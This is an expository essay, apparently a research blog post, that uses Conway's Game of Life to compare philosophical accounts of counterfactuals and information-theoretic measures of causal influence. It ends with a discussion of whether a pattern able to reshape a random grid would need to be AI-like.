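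Unreachable states are misleading if the question is what could have happened on this grid, or what something living on it could bring about. An example is "what if the patch were here at step 10?", where the patch is Salo and Törmä's and the grid started without it. No process on the grid could have produced the patch. If the grid did start with it, "what if a glider had destroyed the patch?" is a reasonable question.

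Excluding unreachable states can also take a lot of computation. In *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, Salo and Törmä (2023) proved that recognising patterns without a predecessor is coNP-complete. This is as hard as showing that an arbitrary logical formula has no solution, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For an infinite grid filled with a repeating pattern, no algorithm can always decide whether a predecessor exists. Running the rule forward is easy by comparison, so most of the difficulty comes from requiring each alternative to have a lawful past.

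### Keeping the past or keeping the laws

Philosophers face the same problem about the real world if its laws are deterministic. Dorr's example is a reader who could have blinked once more than they did. The past and the laws together entail how often the reader blinks, so they could not both have been the same if the reader had blinked once more. Unless we change the level at which we describe the world, we therefore have to deny that the past would have been the same, deny that the laws would have been the same, or deny that we can combine those two claims to conclude that both would have been the same together.

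A good test case is a glider gun, a pattern that stays in one place and sends out gliders, one every 30 steps in a well-known version. Suppose a gun has been running since step 0, and we ask what would have happened if one glider, already in flight, had been missing at step t.

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), David Lewis holds the past fixed rather than the laws. On his view, history would have been exactly the same until shortly before the blink. Then a "small miracle", a local exception to a law, would have occurred, probably in the reader's head, and the laws would have held from then on. This fits how people reason about John's breakfast, since they take the earlier mornings for granted.

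In Life the miracle can be as small as one cell. Suppose the middle cell of the glider's bottom row is dead for one step when the rule requires it to be live:

```
 step t − 2     step t − 1     step t

   . # .          . . .         . . .
   . . #          . . #         . . .
   # . #          . # .         . . .
```

The glider is gone two steps later, with no further exceptions, and the gun produces the next glider on schedule. A larger exception could remove all five cells at step t, so there is a trade-off between keeping the exception small and having it happen late. Lewis accepted a short transition before the supposed event for this kind of reason.

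If one miracle is allowed, it is not obvious why a second one shouldn't cancel its effects. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* discusses the case of Richard Nixon pressing a button that would start a nuclear war. A history in which a second miracle stops the signal in the wire seems closer to ours than one with a war. Lewis could reply that this history still differs from ours, and that removing every trace would take a large, widespread miracle, because pressing the button leaves fingerprints, a click on a tape and light travelling into space. This reply is weaker in Life, where a glider crossing empty space leaves no traces, so a second exception in a few cells would restore the actual history completely. Lewis's analysis was also supposed to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*,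 Elga argues that it often fails to do so where irreversible processes are involved. That explanation is less needed in Life, because its rule already runs in one direction.

Dorr's main objection uses the example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true and deterministic. Nancy thinks the law has exceptions. If the past stays fixed and the laws differ instead, Nancy would have been right if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern. Frank could also avoid regretting any foolish act by telling himself that, had he acted otherwise, his life's work would have been a mistake.

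Dorr therefore keeps the laws and lets the past vary, all the way back to the beginning. He argues that the differences can be tiny. In the physical theories he considers, a starting state close enough to the actual one leads to a history that stays as close as we like to the actual history for any finite time. Small differences also tend to grow quickly, so some of the histories that match ours almost perfectly until a moment ago should include an extra blink.

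This argument does not carry over to Life, where two grids cannot differ by less than a whole cell. A lawful past can still leave most of the grid's history unchanged. For example, a second glider could start far away and hit the first just before step t, in one of the collisions that destroy both gliders. The gun and the rest of the stream would keep their actual history, but the grid would have contained an extra glider since step 0. Dorr treats one of his hard cases similarly. No lawful history could match ours until yesterday and then have a large comet hit Washington, but one could keep the Earth's history and change the comet's. If the subsystem is a deterministic program, a lawful past for a different action may have to include different source code. The damaged köynnös has no lawful past, so the approach gives no answer for it.

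The obvious objection to backtracking is that it makes the distant past depend on whether somebody blinks now, which sounds like backward causation. Dorr replies that Lewis's transition already makes the recent past depend on the present, and that such dependence need not be causal. The reply is fair against Lewis, but it also means we can't infer causes directly from Dorr's counterfactuals.

### Keeping both

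Gallow uses bets to argue that neither letting the laws fail nor letting the past vary is acceptable. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and never fail. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. Bet a is clearly better. But if choosing differently would have required a miracle, somebody who takes a has to think, "If I had taken b, there would have been a miracle, and I would have won $11." Theories that recommend the act with the best expected consequences then favour b. People who let the past vary face the same problem if the bets are instead on whether the initial conditions were c, where you are certain that they were.

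Gallow wants to say that the laws would have held and that the initial conditions would have been the same, without making the seemingly safe inference that both would have been true together. The corresponding inference about control fails, because you can lack control over each of two facts and still have control over whether both are true. If you could have flipped a coin but didn't, you had no control over whether it failed to land heads, since no choice of yours would have guaranteed heads. The same goes for tails. But you did have control over whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because flipping it would have ruled that out.

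The formal reason is a restriction on causal models. Gallow evaluates a counterfactual by setting one variable and holding fixed whatever it does not influence, and he requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible. The initial conditions and the absence of miracles together determine your choice, so a model that includes your choice can include either the initial conditions or whether there is a miracle, but not both. If the glider had been erased, then, one model gives the result that the rule would have held and another that the starting grid would have been the same, but whether both would have been true has no answer. The glider does not influence the gun, so the gun carries on as before.

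*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* raises eleven objections. One is that two correct partial models of the world's causal structure should combine into a larger correct model, but Gallow's don't. Another is that, under Gallow's theory, you should bet that the laws hold and bet that the initial conditions are c, but the theory doesn't determine whether you should take a single bet that amounts to both. Gallow accepts that such cases are unclear and doesn't regard them as counterexamples. The gap seems a real weakness, because it leaves the original puzzle's question unanswered. It is especially hard to avoid in Life, since anyone can run the starting grid and see that the glider is there at step t.

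### Coarser descriptions and earlier branches

*Special-science counterfactuals* (List, 2022) points out that most counterfactual reasoning takes place in sciences that describe the world more coarsely than fundamental physics. A world can be deterministic at the fundamental level and indeterministic at a higher one. In such a world, the past as described at the higher level is compatible with the alternative state, so many counterfactuals in those sciences need neither a miracle nor a different past.

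In Life, for example, suppose a record shows only which large tiles of the grid contain live cells. If one tile contains only a glider, the record lists it as occupied from step 0 to step 9. The record would be the same if the tile had instead contained a diagonal line of 20 live cells, which loses one cell from each end at every step. At step 10 the line is gone but the glider is still there, so the same past, recorded at the level of tiles, can lead to either an empty tile or an occupied one.

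List's proposal works well for questions about tiles, but the erased glider is a pattern of cells, and the rule is still deterministic at that level. A record coarse enough to leave the glider's survival undetermined may also be the same for a working gun and a broken one, and then it won't determine whether another glider follows.

Fernandes chooses the past by asking when the alternative was still likely. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (Fernandes, 2024), the procedure is to rewind to the latest time at which the supposed event A and its absence were both reasonably probable, as near to one half each as possible. The probability that C would have occurred is then

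P(C | A, Prior)

For deterministic laws, Prior is the large-scale history of the world up to and including the branchpoint. Fernandes's best example is a friend, Clare, who meets you at a café. If she had failed to come, you would probably have received a text explaining why, because the most likely reason is some mishap on the way. Editing the state to remove her from her chair leaves out the mishap and the text.

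To apply this to the gun, we have to add probabilities. Suppose that before step 0 somebody tossed a fair coin to decide whether to put the gun on the grid. Until the toss, the glider had a probability of one half of being absent at step t. After the toss, the gun was there and the glider was certain to appear. The branchpoint is therefore the toss, and the branch without this glider has no gun and no later gliders.

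That is good evidential reasoning, since someone who learned that the glider was missing should expect no more gliders, but it is a poor measure of the glider's effect, because the glider has no influence on the gun. Fernandes accepts this distinction and argues that one kind of counterfactual should not have to serve for both evidence and control.

| Account | Would the rule have failed? | Would the starting grid have been different? | Would the next glider still come? |
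|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Yes, in one cell or a few | No | Yes |
| Dorr | No | Yes | Yes, if a collision removed only this glider |
| Gallow | No | No, but no answer on both together | Yes |
| List | No, at the level of tiles | Not at the level of tiles | Open, unless the description tracks the gun |
| Fernandes, with the coin toss | No | Yes, it would have lacked the gun | No |

The pasts affect the answers in the last column only through the grid at step t. Conway's rule computes the next grid from the present one alone, so any two accounts that give the same edited grid at t give the same grid at every later step. Lewis's miracle, a clean collision and a direct edit all produce the actual grid minus one glider. Fernandes's branch produces a grid that also lacks the gun. To measure what a subsystem does to the rest of the grid after t, we can therefore edit the grid directly and leave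 its past unspecified, as long as we say what else is on it at t.

A direct edit leaves in place whatever the subsystem has already done, and this is its main risk. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which a dam bursts and sweeps several cars off a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died, and nobody would have opened an inquiry into vanishing cars. But if we delete the cars at the moment the dam bursts, an inquiry seems likely, because their drivers have already set out and witnesses have already seen them. Similarly, if the glider destroyed a block at step 5, erasing the glider at step 10 does not bring the block back. To find out what would have happened if the glider had never reached the block, we have to make the edit before step 5.

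## Holding the rest fixed and measuring the effect

When we edit a grid directly, we have to state what else is on it. An example with one cell and one of its eight neighbours shows how much this matters. Suppose the neighbour is dead and we bring it to life. The other seven neighbours can be live or dead in 2⁷ = 128 ways. If k of them are live, the cell has k live neighbours before the edit and k + 1 after it.

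| Live cells among the other seven | Settings | If the cell is dead, the flip | If the cell is live, the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | changes nothing | changes nothing |
| 1 | 7 | changes nothing | saves it |
| 2 | 21 | brings it to life | changes nothing |
| 3 | 35 | prevents a birth | kills it |
| 4 to 7 | 64 | changes nothing | changes nothing |

The flip changes a dead cell's next state in 21 + 35 = 56 settings and a live cell's in 7 + 35 = 42. When all seven are dead, the flip changes neither cell's next state.

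We can also score the direction of the effect, with +1 when the flip makes the cell live at the next step and −1 when it makes the cell dead. The average is then (21 − 35)/128 = −14/128 for a dead cell and (7 − 35)/128 = −28/128 for a live one.

To find out what the flip would do on a particular grid, we need only the row for that grid. The counts of 56 and 42 show how often this neighbour makes any difference. The signed averages apply to someone who knows nothing about the other seven cells and treats all 128 settings as equally likely. For that person, the flip lowers the chance that the cell will be live by 11 percentage points if the cell is dead now and by 22 if it is live.

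Even the sign of the average effect depends on how likely each setting is. If each of the other seven cells is live with probability 1/10 instead of 1/2, the flip causes a birth with probability 0.124 and prevents one with probability 0.023. The average effect on a dead cell is then about +0.10, so the flip makes a birth more likely on a sparse grid.

### Seeing a dead corner and making one

Pearl's distinction between observing and setting matters in Life once we assign probabilities to the states of the other cells. Suppose a grid contains only a block half the time and is empty the other half. We want the probability that the block's upper left corner will be live at the next step, given the state of the lower right corner now.

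| Lower right corner | If we see it in this state | If we set it to this state |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 1/2 |
| Live | 1 | 1/2 |

If we see that the lower right corner is dead, the grid must be empty. If we make it dead, the other three cells of the block are still there half the time, and the upper left corner survives with two live neighbours. If we make the lower right corner live on an empty grid, that lone cell dies without bringing any other cell to life. So the lower right corner perfectly predicts the upper left corner but doesn't affect it. A record of past choices can mislead in the same way if whatever prompted the choices also affected the results.

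Information theory measures such relationships in bits. The entropy of a variable is its average uncertainty, −Σ p log₂ p, which is one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information between two variables is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average. The upper left corner's next state has an entropy of one bit, which falls to zero when we see the lower right corner but stays at one bit when we set that corner instead.

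In a communication channel with feedback, earlier outputs can affect later inputs, so conditioning on the inputs can differ from setting them. *Directed Information* (2026) splits the mutual information between inputs and outputs into a forward term, from inputs to outputs, and a backward term, from earlier outputs to inputs. The backward term equals the average gap between conditioning on the inputs and setting them.

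### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, turn mutual information into a measure of influence by replacing observations with interventions. To measure the flow from A to B, they set a group of other variables S to fixed values, which they call imposing S. They then set A to each of its values and compare the results:

I(A → B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a | do(s)) p(b | do(a, s)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a, s)) / q(b | s) ]

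The sum runs over all values s, a and b. The term q(b | s) is the probability of b averaged over the values that A would take with S set to s:

q(b | s) = Σ p(a′ | do(s)) p(b | do(a′, s))

If B's chances are the same whatever A is, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 and there is no flow. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) treats the flow with nothing imposed as the total effect of A on B, and the flow with the variables between them imposed as a direct effect.

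The two versions can differ greatly even for the neighbour flip. Let the cell and its eight neighbours be independent fair coins. If we impose everything except one neighbour, the flow is one bit in the settings where the flip matters and zero elsewhere. The flip matters in 98 of the 256 settings (56 with the cell dead and 42 with it live), so the average flow is 0.38 bits. If we impose nothing else, the cell is live next with probability 49/256 when we set the neighbour live and 91/256 when we set it dead. The flow is then only 0.025 bits, because births caused and births prevented partly cancel.

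Imposing a variable can also reveal an influence that observation alone cannot. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, W is a fair coin, X and Y both copy W, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match. X and Y always match, so Z is always 0 and nobody could learn from observation that W affects it. If we impose Y, then W still changes X, so Z changes with W, and the flow from W to Z is one bit. Unlike with water in pipes, blocking one of the two routes from W to Z has increased the flow.

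In an example similar to the three lamps, two variables, X and Y, start with opposite values and swap them at every step, so the record of each alternates between 0 and 1. Each variable could be copying the other's last value, or each could be inverting its own with no connection between them, and the records would be identical. If we impose the present value of X, the information flow from Y to the next value of X is one bit under copying and zero under inversion.

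We need the mechanisms, or experiments, to calculate these flows, and the result also depends on which states normally occur. Ay and Polani point out that there can be causal dependence even when the flow is zero, because the formula gives no weight to values of S that never occur. In the block example, the flow between opposite corners is zero even if we impose all the other cells, because those cells are either the rest of a block or an empty grid, and in both cases one corner makes no difference to the other. It would make a difference if the upper left corner were dead and the remaining two were live, but that never happens here.

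Other definitions use the same interventions but compare different quantities. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) defines causal information gain as the drop in B's entropy when somebody sets A. In the network of copies above, Z initially has no entropy. Setting X while Y still copies W makes Z as uncertain as a coin toss, so the gain from X to Z is −1 bit. The information flow from X to Z with nothing else imposed is 0, because Z's two values are equally likely whichever value we choose for X. Causal information gain is therefore better for measuring whether an intervention makes the outcome more predictable, while information flow is better for measuring whether the choice of value affects the outcome.

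Information flow also lacks a chain rule, which would let us split the flow from two sources into a part from one source and a further part from the other. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) proposes a measure that has a chain rule and does not disturb the system through interventions.

### Prediction and influence in a cellular automaton

Researchers often measure influence by prediction instead, because prediction needs only a record. A common choice is transfer entropy. It measures how much the present state y of a source improves a forecast of a receiver's next state x′, beyond what the receiver's own last k states, written x⁽ᵏ⁾, already provide:

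T(Y → X) = average of log₂ [ p(x′ | x⁽ᵏ⁾, y) / p(x′ | x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared this with information flow in rule 54, a relative of Life whose cells lie in a row. Each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. The cell will be live if exactly one of the three is live, or if both neighbours are live and the cell itself is dead. The left neighbour therefore affects the result exactly when the right neighbour is dead. If each cell's state were set by a fair coin toss, the direct flow from the left neighbour to the cell would be half a bit. Lizier and Prokopenko measured 0.523 bits in the patterns the rule actually produces.

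Transfer entropy was much lower. It averaged 0.080 bits given the receiver's last 16 states, and 0.193 bits given the other neighbour as well. The difference comes mostly from the background, a repeating pattern that gliders travel across. Each background cell's past predicts its future, so its neighbour adds almost nothing to the forecast. But changing the neighbour would often change the cell, so information flow is about as strong in the background as in the gliders. When a glider interrupts the pattern, the neighbour it is coming from improves the forecast a great deal. Transfer entropy reached 9.22 bits at single cells, while information flow never exceeded 1.07 bits.

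Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct. Transfer entropy identifies the gliders, which carry information across the row. Only information flow answers the counterfactual question, because it identifies the places where an edit would have an effect.

Transfer entropy can be positive where influence is impossible. Nothing in rule 54 travels faster than one cell per step, but Lizier and Prokopenko found values of up to 6 bits between cells two apart, because the distant cell's state was correlated with that of the cell in between. Information flow was zero, as was transfer entropy once they took all the cells in between into account.

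Prediction can stand in for intervention under the right conditions. When Lizier and Prokopenko used only the receiver's last state and included the other neighbour, average transfer entropy was 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow. This works only if the record contains the relevant combinations. Suppose a short circuit can start a fire near flammable material, but the record never includes a short circuit near such material without some other source of fire. Transfer entropy then gives no sign that short circuits cause fires. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend using information flow to find the causes where possible, and then using transfer entropy to study the information those causes transfer.

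*Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy does not measure flow either, because it credits a source with influences that have no single location. Suppose a cell will be live exactly when two coin-toss inputs differ. Neither input alone helps predict the cell, but once we know one, the other determines it, so that bit of information belongs to the pair. Ay and Polani's direct flow similarly assigns one bit to each input, although the cell's next state has only one bit of entropy in total.

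### What caused what on one occasion

The measures so far are averages over many occasions. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, study a single change from one state to the next and ask which parts of the earlier state produced which parts of the later one. They separate background conditions, which stay as they are, from relevant variables, whose every alternative they consider. To find the effect of a part x on a later cell y, they set x to its actual state and average over all states w of the other relevant variables W:

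π(y | x) = (1/N) Σ p(y | do(x, w))

Here N is the number of states that W can take. Every state gets equal weight, however rare it is, so that the result reflects x and not whatever usually sets the other variables. They then compare this with the probability π(y) when x varies as well:

effect ratio = log₂ [ π(y | x) / π(y) ]

A positive ratio means that x made y more likely, and they do not count anything with a negative ratio as an effect. (A similar ratio, with the roles reversed, measures how strongly y points back to x as its cause.)

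The split between background and relevant variables changes the measured effect. In one of their examples, four people vote and a motion needs three yes votes to pass. A, B and C vote yes and D votes no. If all four votes can vary, the motion passes in 5 of the 16 possible combinations and in 4 of the 8 where A votes yes, so the effect ratio of A's vote is log₂ 1.6 = 0.68 bits. If D's no vote is held fixed as background, the motion passes in 1 of 8 combinations and in 1 of the 4 where A votes yes, so the ratio rises to one bit.

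In Life, the choice of what to hold fixed can reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose a dead cell has exactly three live neighbours and comes alive, and we want to measure the effect of one of those three. If the cell and its other seven neighbours all vary, the chance of a live cell next is 49/256 with this neighbour live and 70/256 if it varies too. The log ratio is log₂ 0.7 = −0.51 bits, so by this measure the neighbour did not contribute to the birth. If we instead hold the cell and its five dead neighbours fixed, the chances become 1/4 and 1/8, and the same neighbour has a log ratio of +1 bit. The sign changes because the birth also depended on those five neighbours being dead, and the first calculation averages over their states.

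The equal weights are hard to defend as neutral here, because they amount to a half-full grid, which is far more crowded than most Life grids once they settle. But they do quantify one side of the dispute about the block. The block's corner has a ratio of log₂ 1.2 = 0.26 bits for its own next state, because live cells are in general more likely than dead ones to be live next. A positive ratio is necessary but not sufficient for an effect. Deleting the corner from the actual block makes no difference, since the block repairs itself.

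Albantakis and colleagues add two requirements to find causes made of several parts. A combination must do more than its parts do separately, and each occurrence can have only one actual cause. If a lamp is on exactly when two switches match, neither switch has any effect alone, but the pair does. If the lamp needs both switches on, the pair is the cause. If either switch would have been enough and both were on, their account leaves open which switch was the cause. On many other accounts, both switches would be causes in the last two cases, so a reader who rejects the rule of one cause per occurrence will reject these verdicts too.

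### Scrambling what a system knows

Sometimes the question is about the match between a system and its surroundings, not the state of either. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) imagine taking birds that have hidden food in a forest and placing them in random surroundings. The birds and the forests are unchanged, but a bird's memory no longer matches the location of its food, so more birds die. By contrast, moving rocks between fields has almost no effect on the rocks.

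Formally, the system X and environment Y start with a joint distribution p(x, y). The intervention replaces it with

p(x, y) → p(x) p(y)

Each system state and each environment state is as common as before, and the dynamics are the same. Only the correlation between them has gone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert then run both versions for a time τ and compare how well the system has survived. They measure survival by negative entropy, on the grounds that a living thing has to stay within a small set of states. If S is the entropy of the system at τ, the value of the information is

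ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

This can be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

To find out which information matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of it. In their main example, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one contains food, which amounts to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. It can eat immediately if the food is at its own location or next to it, so it doesn't need to tell those three locations apart. After all the harmless scrambling, 1.37 bits remain. They call this semantic information, the information causally necessary for the system to persist. Destroying all the agent's knowledge lowers its viability after five steps by 22.1 bits.

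The block shows that information can be plentiful but useless. If one corner is the system and the rest of the grid is its environment, the two share one bit, since the corner is live exactly when the rest of the block is there. Scrambling produces two new combinations, each a quarter of the time. One is a block with a missing corner, which repairs itself, and the other is a lone live cell, which dies. One step later the grid contains a block half the time and nothing otherwise, just as it would without scrambling, so the shared bit has no value.

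The results depend on choices that Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave to the scientist, including the division between system and environment, the time τ and the measure of survival. Negative entropy would be a poor measure of a glider's survival, because a destroyed glider often leaves an empty patch, which has zero entropy and would get the best possible score. The probability that a glider is still present would work better. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss this kind of measure and note that it requires somebody to specify in advance which states count as survival.

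### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What varies | What stays fixed | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | The subsystem's state | The rest of the actual grid | What would this change do here? |
| Information flow | The source, over the values it would normally take | The imposed variables, at each of their usual values in turn | How strongly does one part influence another in this system? |
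| Transfer entropy | Nothing, since it uses a record | Nothing, though it allows for the receiver's past | How much does the source help to predict the receiver? |
| Effect ratio | All relevant variables, with equal weights | The background conditions | What did this part contribute to what happened next? |
| Scrambling | Which system state goes with which environment | How common each state is, and the dynamics | Does the system's information help it to persist? |

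Smirnov derives 11 measures of directional influence within one framework, including transfer entropy and Ay and Polani's flow, so the table could be much longer. The measures in it differ most clearly in a world with only one possible history. If the starting grid is certain, every cell has only one possible value at each step. Information flow is zero between any two cells because the source would never take another value. Transfer entropy is zero because there is nothing left to predict, and scrambling changes nothing. A direct edit and the effect ratio still give results, because neither requires the alternative to have had any chance of occurring.

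We can get probabilities from a single history by counting how often each pattern appears across many cells and steps, as Lizier and Prokopenko did, but the answer describes a typical cell. For a question about a particular glider at step 10, it is better to edit the grid directly and use averages only for cells whose states we don't know.

### What a glider can survive

All these methods can also hold the subsystem fixed and vary its surroundings. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer took a glider in an otherwise empty grid and tried all 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 settings of the 24 cells immediately around it. As it moves, a glider alternates between two shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. With rotations and reflections, these make 16 configurations, but by symmetry he needed to test only one of each shape.

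| Shape | Next state as on an empty grid | Different next state, still a glider | Glider destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 8,320 | 64,120 | 16,704,776 |
| Rocket | 15,456 | 7,040 | 16,754,720 |

99.57 per cent of settings destroy the wedge and 99.87 per cent destroy the rocket. The settings that a glider survives fall into six classes, four for the wedge and two for the rocket. All the settings in a class turn a given glider into the same next glider, but the live cells left around it can differ, and these may change or destroy it at later steps. In one class of 8,192 settings, the glider reverses direction, and 11 of the 24 cells can be live or dead without affecting this.

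The title comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used "cognitive domain" to mean the interactions a living thing can undergo without losing its identity. Beer accepts that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. That term also seems better for a glider, since the study establishes which differences affect the glider and doesn't require it to know anything.

How a setting affects the glider depends on the glider's state. Many settings that only turn a wedge would destroy a rocket, and only 1,148 settings leave both shapes to carry on as they would on an empty grid. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, also group environments by the change of state they produce, using Life as their example. As a first step towards measuring agency, they propose comparing how much the system and the environment each contribute to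 the system's next state.

Beer's counts let us calculate how much information a wedge's next state gives about its surroundings. If all 72,440 survivable settings are equally likely, the next state gives 1.74 bits. If all 16.8 million settings are equally likely and we count destruction as a single outcome, it gives only 0.05 bits, because the result is nearly always destruction. The two calculations use the same glider and rule but different sets of alternatives.

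An experimenter who chooses the surroundings afresh at each step can take a glider from any of its 16 configurations to any other in at most four steps. On an ordinary grid, the surroundings instead follow Conway's rule, and the glider changes them as it passes. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) therefore maps both the glider's responses to its environment and the environment's responses to the glider, for grids small enough to cover completely. The two maps together determine which lives a glider can have.

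A second ring of cells also matters, because a moving glider enters some of the cells around it, and the next states of those cells depend on that ring. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul included it in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, for a total of 78 cells. Of the arrangements with a glider in the middle, about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ still have one a step later and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ do not, so the glider survives in roughly one in 800.

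### Perception and action

Biehl and Polani turn this kind of grouping into a general definition of perception. In the simplest case, an agent has a memory state m and an environment state e, and its next memory state m′ depends on both. Two environments e₁ and e₂ are the same perception if

p(m′ | m, e₁) = p(m′ | m, e₂) for every m and m′

An agent cannot respond differently to two environments in the same group, and the groups together capture everything the environment does to the agent in one step.

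A glider has no fixed set of memory cells, so for patterns they hold the past fixed. They take all the entities that share the glider's history up to time t and group them by their state at t+1. Two environments count as the same perception if they give the same probabilities for those next states. If the entity set consists of gliders in Beer's sense, a wedge should have four perceptions, matching his four classes. Environments that destroy the wedge do not count as a fifth, because the definition includes only environments in which some entity with that past continues.

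The definition also requires that no single history contain two entities that share a past but later differ. Otherwise the probabilities of their futures could add up to more than one. This restricts which patterns we can count as entities. For example, the set can't include both a whole glider and the same glider listed without one of its cells from step 11 onwards, because the two share a past and would both appear in the same history.

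The definition of action instead holds the environment fixed. For an agent with memory M and environment E, Biehl and Polani show that actions exist exactly when

H(M at t+1 | E at t) > 0

This is the uncertainty that someone who knows the agent's entire environment still has about the agent's next state. With n possible next states, it is at most log₂ n bits, so two alternatives, such as the gliders that differ by one swapped pair of cells, give at most one bit. This requires more than Beer's study, which required only that the glider survive.

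Even under the stricter condition, a cell that changed at random would count as acting, because the change could not be predicted from anything outside the cell. Biehl and Polani leave such cells to be excluded by the choice of entity set or by a later account of goals.

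## From single effects to what a subsystem can bring about

A cell that changes at random can affect its neighbours, but we wouldn't say that it brings anything about. To bring something about, a part of the grid has to produce a particular result and still produce it when its surroundings are different.

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) poses a problem of this kind, which he calls the control question. A Life grid has 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. We may fill a square of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells in the top left corner however we like. All the other cells start with random values, which we don't see before we choose. Can we fill the corner so that after 10⁶⁰ steps the whole grid looks like a smiley face?

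We can't do this for every possible filling of the other cells. Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, imagines that the opposite corner contains a copy of our pattern turned through 180 degrees, with nothing in between. The grid then stays symmetrical under that rotation forever, so it can never become a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint therefore requires success for at least 99 per cent of fillings. He also requires only a resemblance to a simple target, because some grids can't be reached. Some have no predecessor, and for any one filling of the rest, the corner's 2^(10⁴⁰) possible contents lead to at most that many of the 2^(10⁶⁰) possible grids.

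In another comment, Paul Christiano argues that the task would be impossible on average in a reversible world, where no two states lead to the same next state. We can check this by counting. Once the corner is chosen, each filling of the rest of the grid would end in a different final grid. Success in 99 per cent of cases would then need at least 0.99 × 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) different grids that all look like the face, and there are far fewer than that if the face is clear enough to notice. Life doesn't have this obstacle, because many different grids can lead to the same one.

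### Clearing the debris

The random cells are a more practical obstacle. According to Oscar Cunningham, who also commented on Flint's post, Life enthusiasts agree that they would quickly settle into "ash", a scatter of small patterns that are stable or oscillate. He doesn't expect a rival machine among them. A given pattern of n cells has a chance of 1/2ⁿ of appearing at any one position, so on a random grid of A cells we can expect to find it somewhere if n is less than log₂ A. For 10⁶⁰ cells that limit is about 199, which covers any pattern in a 14 by 14 square but is far too small for a computer. (Cunningham's own figure is 20 by 20, for a grid of 10¹²⁰ cells.)

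A machine can only find out what is in a patch of ash by sending something into it, and an unexpected collision makes more debris. Cunningham tried firing gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping to clear a path, but the debris grew back towards the source. Clearing can also release new gliders. If the ash contains a glider gun firing into an eater, a small pattern that absorbs gliders and survives, removing the eater lets the gun's stream escape.

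Narrow paths are easier to cut. In *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on an enthusiasts' forum, the user itaibn describes firing gliders one after another along a single lane into settled ash. With 200 or 1,000 steps between gliders, the path got longer on average, and in some runs it reached 10,000 cells. Intervals of 30 or 100 steps and odd intervals seemed not to work. At an interval of 200, each extra cell of path took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. Flint allows so many steps that this slowness hardly matters.

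Reliability matters much more. A path could grow or shrink by hundreds of cells by chance, and one common type of eater can absorb any stream that arrives at a fixed interval. A method for widening the path looked promising until itaibn ran more tests in January 2015 and found that it failed. Another participant pointed out that a self-copying machine doesn't need a foolproof cleaner, because the number of copies still grows on average if it fails less than half the time. A giant face probably needs better odds, because a failed attempt can throw debris into finished areas.

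Dave Greene, a Life expert, later commented on Flint's post that enthusiasts had made significant progress, and linked to experiments from October 2021. He thought a workable cleaner was much more likely than a year earlier and might achieve the 99 per cent, but the technology was not yet fully proven.

Building things in Life is much easier in empty space. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* quotes the mathematician Adam Goucher's suggestion that, once gliders have assembled a universal constructor (a machine that builds other patterns from instructions), one more glider's distance from it could encode the entire blueprint. As far as Salo and Törmä knew in 2022, every method of running an unbounded computation in Life needed the rest of the grid to be empty, or at least not to interfere. They wrote that they could say "essentially nothing" about what happens on random grids.

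One commenter thinks everything depends on whether anyone can build a wall that protects one side from whatever is on the other. Salo and Törmä's patches come close to such a wall, though nothing can build or restore them. Overlapping copies can form a closed ring, and if the ring is at least 22 cells thick, no influence can cross it without permanently destroying part of it. So if the ring is intact, nothing has got in so far. But a glider can still destroy the ring, so it doesn't protect the inside from future gliders.

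### Would the pattern have to be an AI?

Flint suggests that one could draw the face by building an AI in the corner that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses about them and acts on the results. His AI hypothesis is that any successful pattern would have to work in essentially this way, through perception, cognition and action that are "recognizably AI-like". To exclude cases like an exploding star, which affects a region much larger than itself, he counts only patterns that could arrange such a region into an arbitrary simple shape.

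itaibn, who took part in this discussion too, replied that it might take great intelligence to design the pattern but very little to be it. Ash is statistically the same everywhere, so if a cleaning routine works at all, it should work across the whole grid, and the designer can build it in from the start. Vanessa Kosoy similarly objected that the rule and the distribution of starting grids are simple and known, whereas an AI would also have to learn such things for itself.

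Flint answered that matter in our universe is also spread roughly evenly, yet a small device would seem to need something like an AI to rearrange the cosmos. itaibn replied that our universe is even only at the largest scales, and that intelligence is useful for dealing with the stars, planets and raindrops found at smaller scales; ash has no comparable variety.

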